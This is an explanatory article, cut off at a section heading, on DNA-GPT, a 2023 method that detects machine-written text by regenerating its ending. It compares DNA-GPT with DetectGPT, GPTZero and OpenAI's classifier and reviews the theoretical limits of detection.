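# DNA-GPT: detecting and attributing machine-written text by regenerating it

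## Detecting machine-written text in early 2023

DNA-GPT is a method for testing whether a known language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, wrote a given text. It cuts the text in two, has the model continue the first part several times, and measures how closely the continuations match the original second part. DNA stands for Divergent N-Gram Analysis, where an n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. Yang, Cheng and colleagues described the method in *DNA-GPT* in May 2023 and presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2024. They worked at the University of California's Santa Barbara and Los Angeles campuses and at NEC Laboratories America.

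OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late November 2022. Reports of students handing in its essays as their own soon followed, and in January 2023 New York City's education department said it was blocking ChatGPT on school networks, according to Michigan Public's *A college student created an app that can tell whether AI wrote an essay* (2023). Teachers had few good ways to check whether a student had used it. *The Science of Detecting LLM-Generated Texts* (Tang, Chuang and Hu, 2023) describes an instructor at Texas A&M University who pasted students' final assignments into ChatGPT and asked whether it had written them. A chatbot's answer to that question is very weak evidence, because the model has no record of what it wrote for other people.

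### How a language model writes

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, based on all the text so far. The software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the step.

Some of these draws are nearly certain, and others are very uncertain. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) lists the probabilities that gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, gave when completing a sentence. After "My least favorite TV show is Breaking Bad", the token "because" had a probability of 96.6% and a comma 2.3%. After "My least favorite TV", the model gave "show" a probability of 56% and "My", which would have restarted the sentence, 44%.

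The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which for a few hundred tokens is a vanishingly small number. Researchers therefore work with logarithms, which they can add up:

log p(text) = log p(token 1) + log p(token 2 | token 1) + log p(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) + …

The result is zero or negative, and the closer it lies to zero, the more probable the passage is under that model.

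Temperature, written T, controls how random the draws are. In effect, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20% at T = 1, they become 88% and 12% at T = 0.7, the setting Yang and colleagues used for most of their experiments, and 73% and 27% at T = 1.4. As T approaches zero, the software picks the top token every time, and the model gives almost the same answer whenever it receives the same prompt. Many systems also exclude unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable ones, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set whose combined probability passes a chosen limit.

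How much of this an outsider can see depends on what the model's owner reveals. Yang and colleagues call a setting black-box if the detector has only the text that the model returns for a given input, and white-box if it also has the probability of each token. White-box access in this sense does not include the model's internal weights. (Tang and colleagues reserve the term for full control of the model, enough to plant a hidden watermark in its output.)

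### How to score a detector

Most detectors give a text a score, with higher scores meaning it is more likely to be machine-written, and the user chooses a threshold above which to flag it. Lowering the threshold catches more machine text but also flags more human text. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of machine texts that the detector flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of human texts that it flags.

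Researchers usually report the AUROC to compare detectors without fixing a threshold. It is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate, and it equals the chance that a randomly chosen machine text scores higher than a randomly chosen human text. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector gives 100%, which some papers write as 0.5 and 1.

AUROC is an average over all thresholds, including ones that no school could tolerate. Imagine two detectors, each run on 100 human and 100 machine texts:

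- Detector A scores 90 of the machine texts above every human text and the other 10 below every human text.
- Detector B scores 10 of the human texts above every machine text and the other 90 below every machine text.

Both detectors have an AUROC of 90%, because each scores a random machine text above a random human text 90% of the time. But if only one in 100 human texts may be wrongly flagged, detector A still catches 90 of the machine texts, while detector B catches none because its ten highest scores all belong to human texts. The share of machine texts caught at this limit is the true positive rate (TPR) at a 1% false positive rate (FPR).

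Yang and colleagues tested the commercial detector GPTZero on text from OpenAI's model text-davinci-003. GPTZero's AUROC was nearly the same on answers to Reddit questions (95.65%) and scientific abstracts (95.87%), but at a 1% false positive rate it detected 54.5% of the machine-written answers and none of the machine-written abstracts.

The false positive rate matters most to a student accused of submitting machine-written text. Tang and colleagues argue that researchers should routinely report the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, as people in computer security already do. They add that writers with unusual prose, including non-native speakers, may face a higher risk of false accusation than the average suggests.

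### Classifiers trained on examples

The obvious way to build a detector is to train a model on labelled human and machine texts. *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text*, dated 31 January 2023, describes how OpenAI built one by fine-tuning a language model on pairs of human and machine texts on the same topic. The machine texts came from a variety of models from OpenAI and other organisations.

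In OpenAI's published results on a deliberately hard set of English texts, its classifier labelled 26% of the machine-written texts and 9% of the human-written ones "likely AI-written". If those rates held for 1,000 essays, 100 of them machine-written, the classifier would catch 26 of the 100 and wrongly flag 81 of the 900 human-written ones, so about three in four accusations would be false. OpenAI warned against using the tool as the main basis for a decision, called it very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters, and recommended it for English only. It withdrew the classifier on 20 July 2023, citing its "low rate of accuracy".

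Edward Tian, a 22-year-old student at Princeton University, released GPTZero online on 2 January 2023. More than 30,000 people tried it within a week, Michigan Public reported. It used low perplexity and low burstiness as signs that a machine had written the text. Perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, measures how surprising a text is to a language model. Burstiness measures how much the sentences vary, on the theory that people mix long and short ones while models write more evenly. Tian acknowledged that the app made mistakes. Both quantities are simple statistics, but Yang and colleagues class GPTZero with the trained classifiers because its makers trained it to judge them.

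A trained detector depends on the examples it has seen. Eric Mitchell and colleagues at Stanford University tested this in the paper that introduced DetectGPT, a rival method described below. They took classifiers that OpenAI had trained on millions of samples from GPT-2, a 2019 model, and ran them on unfamiliar kinds of text. The classifiers did about as well as DetectGPT on English news, did clearly worse on English medical writing, and failed completely on German. New language models also kept appearing, and each one potentially required new examples and more training.

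### Using the model's own probabilities

A training-free, or zero-shot, detector avoids that cycle. It uses the behaviour of a language model directly and needs no labelled human and machine texts. The simplest version computes the average log-probability of a passage and flags it as machine-written if the value is high.

Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush (2019), in *GLTR*, built a visual tool on a related idea. Most systems produce fluent text by drawing mainly from the most probable words, whereas people regularly choose words that a model ranks low. For each word in a text, GLTR uses a language model to rank every possible next word and finds the rank of the one actually used. It colours the word green if it ranks in the top 10, yellow in the top 100, red in the top 1,000, and purple below that. Nearly unbroken green and yellow suggests that a machine wrote the text. In the paper's samples,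 human texts used words from outside GPT-2's top 100 about 2.4 times as often as machine texts did.

Gehrmann and colleagues tried the tool on 35 students in a university course on language processing. The students judged five texts without the colours and then five with them, and their accuracy rose from 54% to 72%. Some of that gain may have come from practice, since the coloured texts always came second, after a short tutorial.

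DetectGPT appeared in January 2023 and was the strongest training-free method when Yang and colleagues began work on DNA-GPT. Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023) observed that a passage's log-probability alone is a crude signal, because a plain human sentence can also be probable. They looked instead at how slight changes in wording affect the log-probability.

1. Take the candidate text, meaning the text whose origin is in question, and blank out random two-word stretches until about 15% of the words are gone.
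2. Have a second model fill in the blanks. Mitchell and colleagues used T5, a model trained for exactly this kind of gap-filling. The result is a lightly reworded version of the passage with roughly the same meaning.
3. Repeat this to get up to 100 reworded versions.
4. Have the suspected source model compute the log-probability of the original and of each reworded version.
5. Subtract the average for the reworded versions from the value for the original, and divide by the standard deviation of the reworded versions' values.
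6. If the result exceeds a threshold, flag the passage as machine-written.

Before the division in step 5, the quantity is

d(x) = log p(x) − average of log p(x̃)

where x is the candidate text and x̃ stands for its reworded versions. With invented numbers: if a passage has a log-probability of −400 and its rewordings average −430, then d is 30, a large drop. If another passage has −480 and its rewordings average −482, some of them landing above the original, d is only 2. The first pattern is typical of a model's own output and the second of human writing.

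This happens because the model's output tends to sit near a local peak of its own probability function, so almost any small change lowers the probability. Rewording a human-written sentence may raise its probability as easily as lower it. Mitchell and colleagues relate this difference to curvature. Under some simplifying assumptions, d is proportional to the negative trace of the Hessian, the sum of second derivatives that describes how sharply the function bends down around a point. Text has no derivatives, so they imagine a continuous space of meanings in which a small step corresponds to a small edit. The rewordings therefore have to be sensible. Detection was poor when the researchers filled the blanks with random tokens, since nonsense lowers the probability of any passage, whoever wrote it.

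DetectGPT's best-known result is on fake news. Mitchell and colleagues gave GPT-NeoX-20B, an open model with 20 billion parameters, the first 30 tokens of real news articles and had it write the rest. The best earlier training-free method, which averages the logarithms of the tokens' ranks, separated these articles from the real ones with an AUROC of 0.81. DetectGPT reached 0.95, the widest margin in the comparison. With the same model, DetectGPT led by 0.79 to 0.76 on Wikipedia-style paragraphs and trailed by 0.93 to 0.95 on short stories. It also needed a lot of computation, because accuracy kept improving up to about 100 rewordings and the source model had to score each one.

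### What the existing detectors lacked

DetectGPT needs the source model's probabilities for the text being tested. OpenAI's older models provided them, but Mitchell and colleagues noted that ChatGPT did not. Users of GPT-4 and gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT, received only text. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability*, chat models accounted for 97% of GPT use through the company's programming interface in July 2023, and the chat interface still lacked log-probabilities. The same announcement set January 2024 as the retirement date for text-davinci-003, which did reveal some probabilities. A detector could score the text with a different model, but Mitchell and colleagues found that this made DetectGPT less accurate.

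According to its *Changelog*, OpenAI added log-probabilities to the chat interface on 15 December 2023, seven months after DNA-GPT appeared. They covered only the tokens the model writes in its reply. DetectGPT has to score an essay that is already finished, so it still lacked the log-probabilities it needed.

The other shortcoming was that a trained classifier returns only a label or a percentage, which teachers cannot inspect and students cannot dispute. Yang and colleagues thought this especially serious in education. GLTR was a partial exception because it shows which words were predictable to a language model, but a person writing plainly on a familiar subject would also be expected to use predictable words. Yang and colleagues wanted a detector that needed only a model's text output and could offer more concrete evidence by showing whole phrases from the disputed text that the suspected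 model had reproduced when given only the opening.

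## How DNA-GPT works: the design of 2023

Yang and colleagues noticed that a language model given the same opening several times tends to finish it in very similar words, whereas human endings vary more. DNA-GPT relies on this pattern: if the model wrote a text, the new endings it generates from the text's opening should resemble the original ending.

### Cutting the text and regenerating the rest

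The test runs as follows:

1. Choose a truncation ratio, γ, which is the share of the candidate text to keep. With γ = 0.5 and a text of 300 tokens, the first 150 become the prefix (X) and the other 150 become the original continuation (Y0).
2. Hold back the original continuation and ask the suspected model to continue from the prefix. A tester who knows the original prompt, meaning the instruction that produced the text, sends that too.
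3. Repeat the request to collect K regenerated continuations, Y1 to YK.
4. Compute a score for how closely they match Y0. The BScore needs only the text, and the WScore needs token probabilities as well.
5. Flag the candidate text as machine-written if the score exceeds a threshold.

In their main tests, Yang and colleagues kept the first 50% or 70% of each text as a prefix and collected 10 or 20 continuations. A very short prefix lets the model take the text in another direction, while a very long one leaves little to compare. The tester sometimes has the original prompt, such as the public question behind a Reddit answer, but usually lacks the instruction behind a fake news article.

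The paper's main example is an answer to a biomedical question, whether the scale of an analysis affects the identification of racial disparities in breast cancer mortality. The cut falls inside a word, after "smaller-sca", so the model has to begin with "le". Three of the 20 regenerated continuations shared long stretches with the original. Two matched it for the first 18 words, up to "larger-scale analyses", and then diverged. The third began differently but matched the original at "may reveal disparities that are not apparent in" and, later, in most of the closing sentence.

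### The black-box score

The BScore turns this kind of overlap into a number:

BScore = (1/K) Σₖ Σₙ n log(n) × |grams(Yk, n) ∩ grams(Y0, n)| / (|Yk| × |grams(Y0, n)|)

Here k runs from 1 to K, n runs from 4 to 25, and grams(Y, n) is the set of different n-grams in a text Y. The top of the fraction counts the n-grams that the regenerated and original continuations share. Dividing by the number of n-grams in Y0 gives the share of the original that the model reproduced. Dividing by |Yk|, the length of the regenerated continuation, offsets the advantage of a long continuation, which has more chances of a match. (The formula in the paper's overview diagram lacks this length term.)

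The weight n log(n) rises from about 5.5 for a run of four to 80 for a run of 25, because long matches are much less likely to be coincidences. Yang and colleagues chose it by trial. They started at runs of four as a compromise between AUROC and the share of machine texts caught at a 1% false positive rate, and stopped at 25 because longer overlaps were rare. They conceded that n log(n) might not be the best weight. An exponential weight gave a higher average AUROC on both models they tested, although it caught fewer machine texts from text-davinci-003 at the same false positive rate.

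As a worked case, take an original and a regenerated continuation of 10 tokens each that share a single run of six. That run contains three runs of four, two of five and one of six:

| n | Shared n-grams | n-grams in Y0 | Weight, n log(n) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 7 | 5.545 | 5.545 × 3 / (10 × 7) = 0.238 |
| 5 | 2 | 6 | 8.047 | 8.047 × 2 / (10 × 6) = 0.268 |
| 6 | 1 | 5 | 10.751 | 10.751 × 1 / (10 × 5) = 0.215 |

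The total is 0.721. If a second regenerated continuation shares no run of four with the original, it scores 0, even if it paraphrases the original closely. The BScore for K = 2 is the average of the two scores, 0.360.

The score can exceed 1, and an exact copy of the 10 tokens would have scored 9.7. Users therefore have to choose a threshold by running DNA-GPT on texts of known origin, even though the method involves no training.

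The paper's appendix has three pairs of texts on the same topic, which the authors picked to show high, medium and low overlap:

| Topic | BScore of human text | BScore of machine text |
|---|---|---|
| Moving wildlife to new habitats | 0.004 | 0.396 |
| Measuring head and neck tumours | 0.001 | 0.144 |
| Laypeople inserting an airway mask | 0.000 | 0.026 |

In the wildlife example, one regenerated continuation repeated the machine text's 19-word closing sentence exactly. The human abstract also shared a phrase with a regenerated continuation, but it was the stock academic wording "findings underscore the importance of". A threshold of 0.01 would separate all six texts. Still, the machine scores differ by a factor of 15, and the lowest is not far above the human scores.

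### The white-box score

With token probabilities, the detector can compare how probable the continuations are and ignore whether their words match:

WScore = log p(Y0 | X) − (1/K) Σₖ log p(Yk | X)

Suppose four regenerated continuations have log-probabilities of −190, −205, −199 and −206, an average of −200. If the same model wrote the original continuation, Y0, under the same conditions, Y0 is one more draw from the same distribution. Its log-probability might be −203, for a WScore of −3. A person's continuation might have a log-probability of −320, for a WScore of −120. The model's own text should have an average WScore of about zero, and most human text should have a strongly negative WScore. The continuations need to be of similar length, because every extra token lowers the log-probability.

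The WScore uses a subtraction similar to DetectGPT's, but it needs no rewording model because the comparison texts come from the suspected model. Like DetectGPT, it has the practical limitation of requiring the probability of a text that already exists. The log-probabilities in OpenAI's chat interface therefore supply the WScore's second term, which covers the regenerated texts, but not its first, which covers the existing text.

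### Shared phrases as evidence

The black-box test also yields a list of matching phrases. For each length n, Yang and colleagues define the evidence as every n-gram of the original continuation that appears in at least one regenerated continuation. A teacher can judge whether these phrases are distinctive or merely common expressions. A long match is stronger evidence because a person is unlikely to write the same 15 or 20 words as the model by chance.

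A match can come from memorisation as well as chance. Yang and colleagues had gpt-3.5-turbo continue a human-written Wikipedia article about the James Bond film *Die Another Day*, and the result shared a 27-word run with the original. The model had evidently memorised the article during training. N-gram evidence alone would make this human text look more suspicious than the machine-written answer about breast cancer. The same problem could arise with any widely reproduced text, such as a famous speech or a standard legal clause.

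Yang and colleagues warn that DNA-GPT can misclassify text even when there is substantial evidence. They recommend using the matches flexibly, especially when judging student plagiarism, and leave the definition of plagiarism to later research.

### The Likelihood-Gap Hypothesis

Yang and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for expecting the two kinds of text to differ. Their Likelihood-Gap Hypothesis is that, after the same prefix, the model's continuations are on average more probable under the model than human continuations are:

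average of log p(Y | X) over machine continuations − average of log p(Y | X) over human continuations > Δ, where Δ > 0

The left-hand side is the gap, and it determines how well the WScore works. The average WScore of human text is the negative of the gap, so when the gap is large and positive, human text scores far below zero on average.

The authors suggest that the gap arises because a model typically maximises log-probability as it writes, while people do not. But ordinary sampling does not maximise log-probability, since it often draws a token other than the most probable one. Even always choosing the top token, as happens near temperature zero, does not guarantee the most probable passage overall.

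At temperature 1, with no tokens excluded, the gap has a simple form:

gap = cross-entropy of human text under the model − entropy of the model's own text

The cross-entropy is the average of −log p over human continuations, and it measures how improbable human writing is under the model. The entropy is the same average over the model's own continuations, and it rises as the output becomes more varied. The cross-entropy minus the entropy can be positive or negative. If people choose word A 90% of the time and word B 10%, while the model chooses them 60% and 40% of the time, the cross-entropy is 0.55 and the entropy is 0.67, so the gap is −0.12. If the two sets of percentages are swapped, the gap is +0.66. If the model imitated people perfectly, the gap would be zero.

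The gap therefore has to be measured, and for some real models it is not positive. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reports both quantities for GPT-2. The model's perplexity was 23.7 on human text, roughly the uncertainty of choosing among 24 equally likely words, and 61.2 on its own long outputs. In natural logarithms, that is a gap of about −0.95 per word, whereas the hypothesis requires a positive gap.

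Larger models did not remove the problem. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) tested base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. The models came from four families and had about 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. Their entropy was well above their loss on human text, and the difference grew as the output got longer. Cao and colleagues attribute this to accumulating errors. In their account, the model writes something slightly odd, has to continue from it, and drifts further. On Wikipedia articles and stories, large models drifted about as fast as small ones.

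Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, lowers entropy and makes human text more surprising to the model. Both effects raise the gap. The largest tuned models had too little entropy, which means a positive gap. ChatGPT and GPT-4 are tuned models, so the hypothesis is plausible for the systems that mattered most to Yang and colleagues. Their plot for text-davinci-003, another tuned model, shows clearly different likelihoods for human and machine answers to Reddit questions. They also mostly sampled at temperature 0.7, which favours probable tokens and so tends to widen the gap. The positive gap therefore looks more like a result of tuning and sampling settings than a general property of machine-written text.

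The BScore counts only repeated wording, so it also requires a model to repeat itself across runs. If two runs that have agreed so far choose the same next token 80% of the time, they will match for 10 tokens in about 11% of cases. If they agree only half the time, they will match for 10 tokens in 0.1% of cases. A model with varied output may thus produce text that is more probable than human writing and still rarely repeat itself.

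### Whether detection is always possible

DNA-GPT appeared during a dispute over whether anyone could reliably detect machine-written text. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, derived a limit that applies to every detector. This limit depends on the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text, the largest difference between the probabilities the two sources give to any one set of texts. TV runs from 0 for identical sources to 1 for sources that never produce the same text.

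The argument is short. At a given threshold, a detector flags some set of texts. The true and false positive rates are the probabilities that the two sources give to that set, so they cannot differ by more than TV:

TPR ≤ FPR + TV

The true positive rate also cannot exceed 1. The area under the highest curve that satisfies both conditions gives the limit on AUROC:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If TV is 0.1, the best possible AUROC is 0.595, little better than guessing. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts can then catch at most 11% of machine texts. Catching 90% at that false positive rate requires a TV of at least 0.89.

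Sadasivan and colleagues expect better models to imitate people more closely, which would shrink TV and make detection harder. They found this pattern in small simulations and across four sizes of GPT-2. To make the GPT-2 calculation feasible, they collapsed the model's vocabulary into five groups of tokens, and they acknowledge that estimating the true distance is extremely difficult. They proved their limit but did not show that TV is small for full-length texts.

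In the main reply, *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) pointed out that a detector may have many samples from the same source, such as all the posts of a suspected bot account. As long as human and machine text differ at all, the total variation distance (TV) between collections of independent samples approaches 1 as the collections grow. The number of samples needed grows with 1/TV², where TV is the distance between single texts, so halving that distance roughly quadruples the number. In one of their experiments, giving a simple classifier two independent passages instead of one raised its AUROC from 73% to 97%.

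Sadasivan and colleagues answered that independent samples are often unavailable. Sentences in one document depend on each other, and a teacher cannot reasonably ask a student for several essays per assignment. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their result to dependent samples, but detection then requires more samples. Their argument works well for a bot with thousands of posts, but for a single essay its main practical lesson is that longer texts are easier to classify.

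Yang and colleagues took the optimistic side. They argued that a positive likelihood gap guarantees a positive TV, and concluded that it is "always possible to distinguish between humans and machines". The guarantee comes from the inequality

Δ ≤ B × TV

where B is the largest size that log p(Y | X) can reach. Rearranged, TV is at least Δ/B. The trouble is that B can be enormous. Take continuations of 150 tokens, in which the least likely tokens have log-probabilities of −20. B is then 3,000, and even a large gap of 100 guarantees only that TV is at least 0.033. If TV were no larger than that, no detector could exceed an AUROC of 0.533.

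This can happen because the gap is a difference between averages, and a few extreme texts can shift an average a lot. If 97% of human continuations were indistinguishable from the model's and the other 3% were wildly improbable, the gap would be large, but a detector would still fail in nearly every case. A positive gap proves that some detector can beat guessing, but not that one can be reliable enough to justify accusing a student.

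### How many continuations are enough

Yang and colleagues also derived how large K has to be. They treat the score as an average distance between Y0 and the regenerated continuations. They assume that these distances are sub-Gaussian, meaning that extreme values are about as rare as in a bell curve, with a spread set by a parameter σ. They also assume that a human continuation is farther from the model's new output, on average, than a machine continuation is, by more than a margin. They call this margin Δ too, although it measures distance, not likelihood.

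Under these assumptions, a K of the order of σ log(1/δ)/Δ² keeps the human and machine averages apart, where δ is the acceptable risk of error. In the paper's proof, each average is within √(σ log(2/δ)/K) of its true value with probability at least 1 − δ, so the two cannot cross once twice that error is smaller than Δ. With invented values of σ = 0.04, δ = 0.05 and Δ = 0.3, seven continuations suffice. If Δ is only 0.15, 27 are needed. Halving Δ roughly quadruples the required K, whereas K grows only logarithmically as δ shrinks.

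This argument depends mostly on the assumption about distance. If a person happens to write exactly what the model would have written, that text has no margin, and a larger K only makes the wrong answer more consistent. Extra continuations give a more accurate picture of how the model writes, but the tester still has only one text from the disputed author, not the independent samples that Chakraborty and colleagues had in mind.

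## The authors' tests of detection, revision and attribution, 2023

Yang and colleagues tested DNA-GPT on text from five models. Three came from OpenAI: text-davinci-003, gpt-3.5-turbo and gpt-4-0314, a fixed version of GPT-4. The other two were open models, GPT-NeoX-20B and Meta's LLaMa-13B. Except in the temperature tests, the models wrote at temperature 0.7 and produced at most 300 tokens.

The main comparison used four English datasets, each with equal numbers of human and machine texts:

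- **Reddit:** 200 answers to physics and biology questions in a forum for simple explanations, from January 2022 to March 2023.
- **Scientific abstracts:** 200 abstracts that appeared on the *Nature* website on 23 April 2023. The models wrote their versions from the papers' titles.
- **PubMedQA:** 150 answers to biomedical research questions.
- **Xsum:** 200 news articles. The models received the first two sentences and wrote the rest.

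The researchers collected the Reddit answers and the abstracts themselves to reduce the chance that the models had memorised them. OpenAI had given September 2021 as the end of its training data, and the researchers tested the abstracts on the day they were published. PubMedQA and Xsum were older public datasets that might have been in the models' training data.

### Results on OpenAI's models

DNA-GPT most clearly outperformed OpenAI's classifier on GPT-4's Reddit answers. It used half of each text as the prefix and regenerated 10 continuations, achieving an AUROC of 99.34% and detecting 91% of the machine answers at a 1% false positive rate. OpenAI's classifier had an AUROC of 71.64% and detected 5%.

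The table below gives the share of machine texts detected at that false positive rate. DNA-GPT's range covers three black-box settings: a 70% prefix with 20 continuations, a 50% prefix with 10 continuations (20 for gpt-3.5-turbo), and a 50% prefix with 10 continuations but no original prompt.

| Model | Dataset | GPTZero | OpenAI's classifier | DNA-GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Reddit | 36.0% | 5.0% | 84.5–91.0% |
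| GPT-4 | Abstracts | 11.1% | 73.0% | 55.0–75.0% |
| GPT-4 | PubMedQA | 44.0% | 52.0% | 15.0–50.0% |
| GPT-4 | Xsum | 36.0% | 30.7% | 12.0–32.7% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | Reddit | 63.0% | 48.5% | 63.5–87.5% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | Abstracts | 5.5% | 94.0% | 82.0–95.0% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | PubMedQA | 40.7% | 34.0% | 51.3–60.0% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | Xsum | 54.7% | 74.0% | 33.3–62.7% |
| text-davinci-003 | Reddit | 54.5% | 49.5% | 53.5–62.5% |
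| text-davinci-003 | Abstracts | 0.0% | 88.0% | 68.0–89.0% |
| text-davinci-003 | PubMedQA | 24.0% | 24.0% | 21.3–29.3% |
| text-davinci-003 | Xsum | 35.3% | 58.7% | 26.0–65.0% |

DNA-GPT beat both trained detectors on AUROC in every row when judged by its best setting for that row. Even with that advantage, it caught a larger share of texts than both detectors in only nine of the 12 rows, although Yang and colleagues write that it was consistently superior on both measures. OpenAI's classifier, for instance, caught 74% of gpt-3.5-turbo's news articles, while DNA-GPT's best setting caught 62.7%.

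In practice, a user has to choose the settings in advance. With them fixed at a 70% prefix and 20 continuations, DNA-GPT caught the most machine-written texts in only four rows, three of them on Reddit.

These shares are also noisy. One per cent of 200 human texts is two texts, so a single odd text among the two or three highest human scores can move the threshold. A threshold that flags two of 200 human texts could have a long-run false positive rate between about 0.1% and 3.6% (95% confidence interval). The measure was unstable on news articles from gpt-3.5-turbo, where two DNA-GPT settings had almost the same AUROC, 97.12% and 96.96%, but one caught 33% of the machine articles and the other 63%.

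The paper also says the trained detectors did much worse on the two new datasets than on the older ones, and attributes this to limited training data. The drop does not fit the results for OpenAI's classifier, which had its highest AUROC on the new abstracts for all three models.

### The comparison with DetectGPT

The WScore and DetectGPT need token probabilities, which OpenAI provided for only one of its three tested models, text-davinci-003. With a 50% prefix and 10 continuations, the WScore had an AUROC of at least 99.87% on every dataset and detected at least 96.67% of the machine texts. DetectGPT, with 100 rewordings per text, had AUROCs from 55.45% on abstracts to 82.11% on news and detected at most 2.4% of the machine texts on any dataset.

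DetectGPT had done far better in its own paper. Mitchell and colleagues tested it on five models and three kinds of text, and its AUROC ranged from 79% to 99%. They had also used 100 rewordings, so the number of rewordings does not explain the difference. Three other things had changed:

- Mitchell's team tested base models, whereas text-davinci-003 had gone through instruction tuning.
- Their models drew tokens from the unmodified probabilities, while Yang's team used temperature 0.7.
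- Their news articles continued the first 30 tokens of a human text. In three of Yang's four datasets, the model answered a question or wrote from a title. An answer may look less probable to a detector that has not seen the question, and the paper does not say whether DetectGPT received it.

The third difference may matter most, because DetectGPT did best on Xsum, where the task was closest to the original. But the published results cannot rule out a fault in how the researchers ran DetectGPT as another explanation. The paper gives few details of these runs, and some are inconsistent. For PubMedQA, an appendix lists 65 machine texts for DetectGPT and 150 for the other detectors, without explaining why. It gives DetectGPT's accuracy as 50.76%, but the counts beside it imply about 70%.

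GPT-NeoX-20B would have made a good control, since both teams used it and its token probabilities were available, but Yang and colleagues report no DetectGPT result for it. Their WScore had an AUROC of 95.57% on news articles generated by the model, close to the 95% that Mitchell and colleagues reported for DetectGPT on the same model and dataset. The temperatures and prompts differed, but these results give no sign of a large general advantage for the WScore.

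On LLaMa-13B, too, the WScore fell short of its near-perfect results elsewhere. Its AUROC was 84.62% on news and 90.35% on Reddit answers, and it detected 20% and 40% of the machine texts, respectively. The black-box score detected more, at 46.67% and 54.5%. OpenAI's classifier had a much lower AUROC but also detected 46.67% of LLaMa's news articles.

### Choosing the settings

The researchers tried seven truncation ratios from 0.02 to 0.98 on three combinations of model and dataset. Detection improved as the prefix grew, then declined, and a ratio of 0.5 worked well in all three. Generating more continuations raised AUROC until it levelled off at about 10 for the black-box score and five for the white-box score. The share of texts caught stopped improving at around five. Since every continuation costs money, they recommend five to 10.

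Temperature had a larger effect. For gpt-3.5-turbo's Reddit answers, they raised it from 0.7 to 1.0 and 1.4. (They also tried 1.8, but the answers turned into gibberish.) DNA-GPT stayed ahead of the two trained detectors, but its AUROC fell and the share of texts it caught fell further, as one would expect of a test that relies on a model repeating its own wording. Yang and colleagues suggest that more continuations might help at higher temperatures, but they did not test this. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) later found poor results for DNA-GPT except at low temperatures or under tight nucleus sampling.

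### When the tester lacks information

The WScore worked nearly as well without the original prompt. The loss was greatest on PubMedQA, where the share of texts detected fell from 96.67% to 89.33%. The black-box score was less reliable. For GPT-4's PubMedQA answers, with a 50% prefix and 10 continuations, the share detected fell from 50% to 15% without the prompt. For GPT-4's news articles, it fell from 30% to 12%, even though AUROC rose from 87.72% to 94.11%.

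A tester could try to reconstruct the prompt. Yang and colleagues showed gpt-3.5-turbo 20 Reddit answers and asked it to guess the questions. They judged 14 of the guesses very similar to the real questions, but did not test whether the guessed questions improved detection.

The abstracts were generated with a detailed instruction to write in the style of the journal *Nature Communications*. To test an approximate prompt, the researchers replaced this instruction with a plain request for a scientific abstract. AUROC fell by about one percentage point, and the share of texts caught fell by 4.5 points.

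Companies also update their models, so the model a tester can reach may differ from the one that wrote the text. The researchers saved Reddit answers from early April 2023 and tested them again in mid-May. AUROC fell from 99.61% to 98.70% for gpt-3.5-turbo and from 99.34% to 98.98% for GPT-4. The share caught for GPT-4 rose from 91% to 98%, which is probably noise. The paper does not establish how much either model changed in those weeks, and its results don't show what would happen after a major upgrade or after a company withdraws the model.

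If the source model is unknown, the tester can use another model's probabilities. The researchers tried two very small models, OPT-125M and the smallest GPT-2, on Reddit answers from all five source models. The AUROC ranged from 68.4% to 82.3%, well below the results with the correct model.

### German text

For a test in German, the researchers took passages of about 200 words from a translation dataset and gave the models the first 20 words. They report only AUROC:

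| Model | DNA-GPT | OpenAI's classifier | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 (white-box) | 92.79% | 90.44% | 12.18% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo (black-box) | 90.09% | 93.98% | 11.43% |

DNA-GPT did well without any German training examples. OpenAI's classifier also did well, although OpenAI had recommended it only for English. GPTZero's AUROC of 12% was far worse than random guessing, though Yang and colleagues describe it as no better than random. In about 88% of pairs of human and machine text, GPTZero scored the human text as more machine-like, so reversing its scores would have made it a fairly good detector.

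### Failure on memorised text

DNA-GPT's worst result came on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles widely used to train language models. The researchers took 300 passages and had the models continue each from its first 30 words. On GPT-4's continuations, DNA-GPT had an AUROC of 90.77%, but at a 1% false positive rate it caught only 0.33%, or one text in 300. Of text-davinci-003's continuations, the black-box score caught 7% and the white-box score 0.67%. OpenAI's classifier caught 33% of GPT-4's texts and 72% of text-davinci-003's.

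The authors attribute this to memorisation. In a sample of 100 prompts from the dataset, 13 of text-davinci-003's outputs copied three consecutive sentences from the original article. A machine's copy of a human-written passage is the same text, so no detector could tell the copy from the original.

Memorisation can also raise the scores of human articles, as in the *Die Another Day* example. This probably explains why the AUROC was respectable even though almost no machine texts were detected. At a 1% false positive rate, only three of 300 human articles may exceed the threshold. If four memorised articles outscore nearly all the machine texts, the threshold has to be above nearly all the machine texts' scores.

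DNA-GPT detected 93% of gpt-3.5-turbo's continuations, although that model had also memorised some of the articles. In one case the model reproduced 26 consecutive words from an article about the planet Upsilon Andromedae b. Yang and colleagues do not explain the difference, but they recommend testing detectors on the newest text available.

Similar memorisation might have contributed to DNA-GPT's low detection rates on Xsum, which dates from 2018. The researchers did not check this.

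### Revised and mixed text

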